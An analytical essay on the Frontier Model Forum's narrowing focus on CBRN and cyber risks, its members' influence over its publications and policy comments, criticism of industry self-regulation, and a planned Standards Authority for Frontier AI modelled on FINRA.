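The Frontier Model Forum's current focus dates from March 2025 at the latest. That month, the Forum wrote in *FMF Response* (2025), its submission on the government's AI Action Plan, that it worked primarily on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats. In 2026, it gave the same examples on its website and no longer mentioned critical infrastructure.

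The change since 2024 is smaller than it looks, because a biological attack threatens public safety, and power grids and hospitals are obvious targets for cyberattacks. The Forum's work also extends somewhat beyond the CBRN and cyber focus. Its information-sharing agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously, and the second round of AI Safety Fund grants included work on AI agents and synthetic content.

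The Forum also dropped the word "independent" from its description of its research aim. In September 2024, the aim was to "advance independent research and science of frontier AI safety". It is now to "advance the science of frontier AI safety and security". The Forum still pays for outside research, which makes the edit less worrying, and its annual report still lists independent evaluations as one of the AI Safety Fund's purposes.

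The publications fit the narrower agenda. Of the 12 issue briefs the Forum listed up to September 2025, four are about biological risks and two are about cyber defence or the security of the models themselves. The other six cover general methods, such as safety evaluations, risk thresholds and measuring the computing power used in training. No title mentions jobs, privacy, discrimination or the concentration of economic power.

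The Forum's membership criteria are broader. Applicants must also acknowledge risks to society, a class of risks that the Forum itself barely works on.

One possible explanation is that a closed forum of developers is more useful for CBRN and cyber risks than for, say, unemployment, because the companies' security and biosafety teams have knowledge that few others have, and much of it is too sensitive to publish. Another is that other organisations already worked on wider questions. In 2023 the founders named two of them, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, and said they wanted to support such efforts rather than replace them.

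A less flattering explanation is that these are the risks competitors can agree to address at the least cost to their business. Preventing people from using their products to make nerve agents would lose them hardly any revenue, whereas work on jobs or privacy would raise questions about how customers ordinarily use those products.

Politics may also have affected the wording. The Forum described its purpose as "safe" development in September 2024 and "secure" development in March 2025, two months after the Trump administration took office. But it returned to "safe" in a September 2025 letter to a federal agency, so it was not strictly matching its wording to the administration's preferences. The Forum does not explain the narrowing in any of these texts, so it is unclear from them which explanation is right.

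A narrow agenda, whatever its cause, may reduce public trust in an industry body. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, three policy experts warned that people would distrust a proposed testing body if it tested only for the dangers that worry AI companies and security agencies, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The Forum's present focus fits that description fairly well.

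### Who writes the Forum's outputs, and whom they bind

Between April and August 2025, the Forum published four technical reports on frontier AI frameworks, which are the companies' plans for managing risk. The reports cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. In its annual report, the Forum describes them as a resource for putting such frameworks into practice and does not mention any requirement that members follow them.

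Members strongly influence the content of the Forum's publications. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum's response to a planned standard for testing AI systems, refers to "the technical expertise of our member firms and the consensus we have developed." Companies are more likely to adopt practices that their own specialists helped develop, but relying on consensus also gives each firm some power over what the Forum can recommend. This matters most for third-party assessments, because outside assessors need access to a company's models and may reach unwelcome conclusions. If one large member refused a certain kind of access, the Forum could hardly present that access as an agreed practice.

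An issue brief from March 2025 is the clearest example of the Forum publishing its members' views on a subject in which they have a stake. It proposes sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, with some made public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept private by the company. The Forum says this approach "reflects preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". There is good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But secrecy can also spare a company embarrassment, and the companies helped decide which results belong in each tier.

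Unlike the reports, the information-sharing agreement, also from March 2025, was signed by the member firms themselves, so it is the Forum output most likely to bind them. But the Forum's page on the agreement covers only its purpose and the three categories of information to be shared. The Forum does not publish the text there or explain whether a firm must report a given discovery, how quickly, or what happens if it doesn't.

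The agreement also falls short of the Forum's mandate on information sharing, which extends to government and civil society, because only the companies have signed it so far. The Forum says it wants to refine the arrangement over time to support work with others. Starting with six firms is a sensible way to build trust, especially when sharing weaknesses that attackers could exploit. But outsiders currently have no right to receive what the companies tell one another and cannot check it.

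The third output is a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported its release on November 10, 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says the framework is meant to give developers, security researchers and policymakers a common way to compare jailbreaks, so they can deal with the most dangerous first. The Forum does not say that members must use it.

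Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, said that Forum staff and security experts from the member companies put the framework together. Amazon and Google DeepMind also said they had contributed. The Forum published supportive statements from five of its six members, and three of those statements came from people who were on its board in December 2025. It published none from Meta, but that is weak evidence that Meta disagreed.

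Outsiders can comment on this first version of the framework until December 21, 2026. The Forum will then review their comments "in consultation with our members", so the members help both to write the framework and to decide which criticisms to accept. They also have an interest in the result, because a company gets bad publicity when a jailbreak of its model receives a high rating. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is a useful check, but it would be stronger if some assessors came from outside the member firms.

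The Forum's publications are not binding, but they can have considerable influence. In 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting guidance on the misuse of AI models, the AI Alliance recommended that NIST integrate and expand on several existing frameworks, including the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations. Practices that six companies have agreed on can thus become a starting point for official guidance that affects many others.

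### What the Forum has told the US government

The Forum's comments to federal agencies mostly support technical guidance and voluntary cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) commended the NIST draft on misuse. In March 2026, its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) thanked a NIST centre for developing "voluntary guidelines" on the security of AI agents. Praise at the start of a letter to an agency is partly good manners, so these openings reveal little about what the members want.

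In its AI Action Plan submission, which is more informative, the Forum asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI capabilities, lead the development of international standards and coordinate with foreign bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also supported programmes, voluntary for developers, in which government experts test models for national security risks before and after release. It neither asked for nor argued against compulsory testing or licences, and it did not ask the federal government to override state AI laws.

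Member firms have since taken different positions on testing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

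The Forum's 2025 position is compatible with both views, because a company can decline voluntary testing. One would expect such a position from an organisation that works by consensus among its members, but it does not prove that they negotiated the wording. Hassabis published his proposal 16 months after the Forum's submission, and Google's view may have changed in between.

Members that want more than the others can also take their more contentious requests to the government themselves. Just Security, a law and policy journal, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that sent the government their own responses on the Action Plan. The Forum's submissions are therefore a poor guide to the full range of what its members ask of government.

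### The fear of weaker regulation

Critics have worried since the Forum's launch that it would give AI companies too much say over the rules for their own products. In 2023, Mark Fagan of Harvard told Confino that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and that companies come to represent their shareholders. Regulators would depend on the companies, which would always know more about how the models work, and the industry might in effect co-write lax rules.

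Fagan expected policymakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it, since its members had knowledge that nobody else could supply. He held policymakers, not the company or association, responsible for preventing undue influence, because only policymakers can put a rule in place.

That reply works only if policymakers can tell good advice from self-serving advice. The Forum's account suggests that they are best placed to do so in its main field. It told the White House that the government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN threats that "does not exist outside of government". Officials know more about weapons than the companies do but less about models, so each can question the other. Officials have less to go on when judging whether a safeguard works or a test is sound. The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations say that people who can test frontier models properly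 are scarce and increasingly concentrated in private companies.

The Forum publishes its briefs and technical reports, so independent researchers can find errors in them. Regulators can also adopt stricter thresholds than the Forum recommends. But the reports show only what the members could agree on, and readers cannot tell whether an earlier draft contained a stronger recommendation that a member rejected.

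The same experts raise a more basic objection to industry money. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers before 2008, which paid the agencies that rated their bonds. (Tabassi now directs the Brookings initiative that Meserole led before he joined the Forum.) The three argue that money from AI companies should have no part in defining what counts as "safe" or "tested", but that the industry may pay for shared testing tools.

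By that standard, industry could properly finance the virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for, because it is a testing tool. The Forum's thresholds for biological risk, which are funded by members' dues, come much closer to defining what is safe. The comparison with credit ratings is less apt, because the Forum does not issue safety grades to its members. The jailbreak framework could bring the Forum closer to issuing such grades if developers used it to rate flaws in their own models and officials relied on the results.

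Other critics doubt self-regulation in general. In September 2026, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). None of the three was reported as naming the Forum, but Gomez's question applies to any body that admits only the largest developers.

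A person who had taken part in the Forum's work said that new organisations of this kind do not necessarily solve the problems of AI governance, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public concern. The remark appears in 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The person is anonymous and offers no example, so the remark deserves limited weight.

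None of these critics identifies a law that the Forum weakened or delayed, but the events of 2026 show how industry coordination can replace public rules. The White House drafted an executive order to create an AI regulator jointly with industry, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Neither the opposition nor the talks that followed appear to have gone through the Forum. Its members' chief executives can reach the president directly, so they need a trade association less than smaller companies would.

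### A planned body with more power

Those talks led to a plan for a separate organisation. On September 24, 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokerage firms.

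Unlike the Forum, the Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing.

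| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority, as of September 2026 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | One director from each member firm | No reported allocation of seats | More public governors than industry representatives |
| Funding | Members' dues | No reported arrangement; Hassabis expected mostly industry money | Industry |
| Government supervision | None beyond ordinary law | None planned | Securities and Exchange Commission |
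| Enforcement | No published penalties | Powers not yet set out | Fines, suspensions and expulsions |

Industry funds both the Forum and FINRA, but FINRA is more independent of the firms it oversees. Its public governors outnumber those from industry, and a federal agency supervises it. Brokers also cannot easily leave, because US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. A company that disliked the Forum's recommendations could ignore them, or resign and stop paying dues.

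The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a concern about "composition drift" even on FINRA's board, where public governors develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. A few board seats for outsiders would not by themselves make the Forum independent, particularly if its members chose the outsiders.

The Forum needs such protections less, since it cannot punish anyone or keep a model off the market. The Authority might need them more. If it had no supervisor like the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would copy FINRA's self-regulation without the public control over it. Its planners did consider outsiders for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 cautions that the planners had not yet formally approached everyone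 on the list.

The Authority's membership was also undecided. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, but those companies could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that competitors would then face rules they had no part in writing. The Forum's publications carry less of that risk because following them is optional.

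In the September reports, the Forum has no role in the new body. 李 mentions it only as an earlier organisation with similar aims, and describes the Authority as an attempt to create a body with more power to enforce standards and take part in testing. Meta's seat on the Forum's board may be one reason the three companies did not use the Forum for this, given Zuckerberg's reported opposition, but none of the reports says so. If the Authority does open, its work on testing and incident reporting will overlap with the Forum's, and three of the Forum's six members will be able to settle those questions there without the other three.
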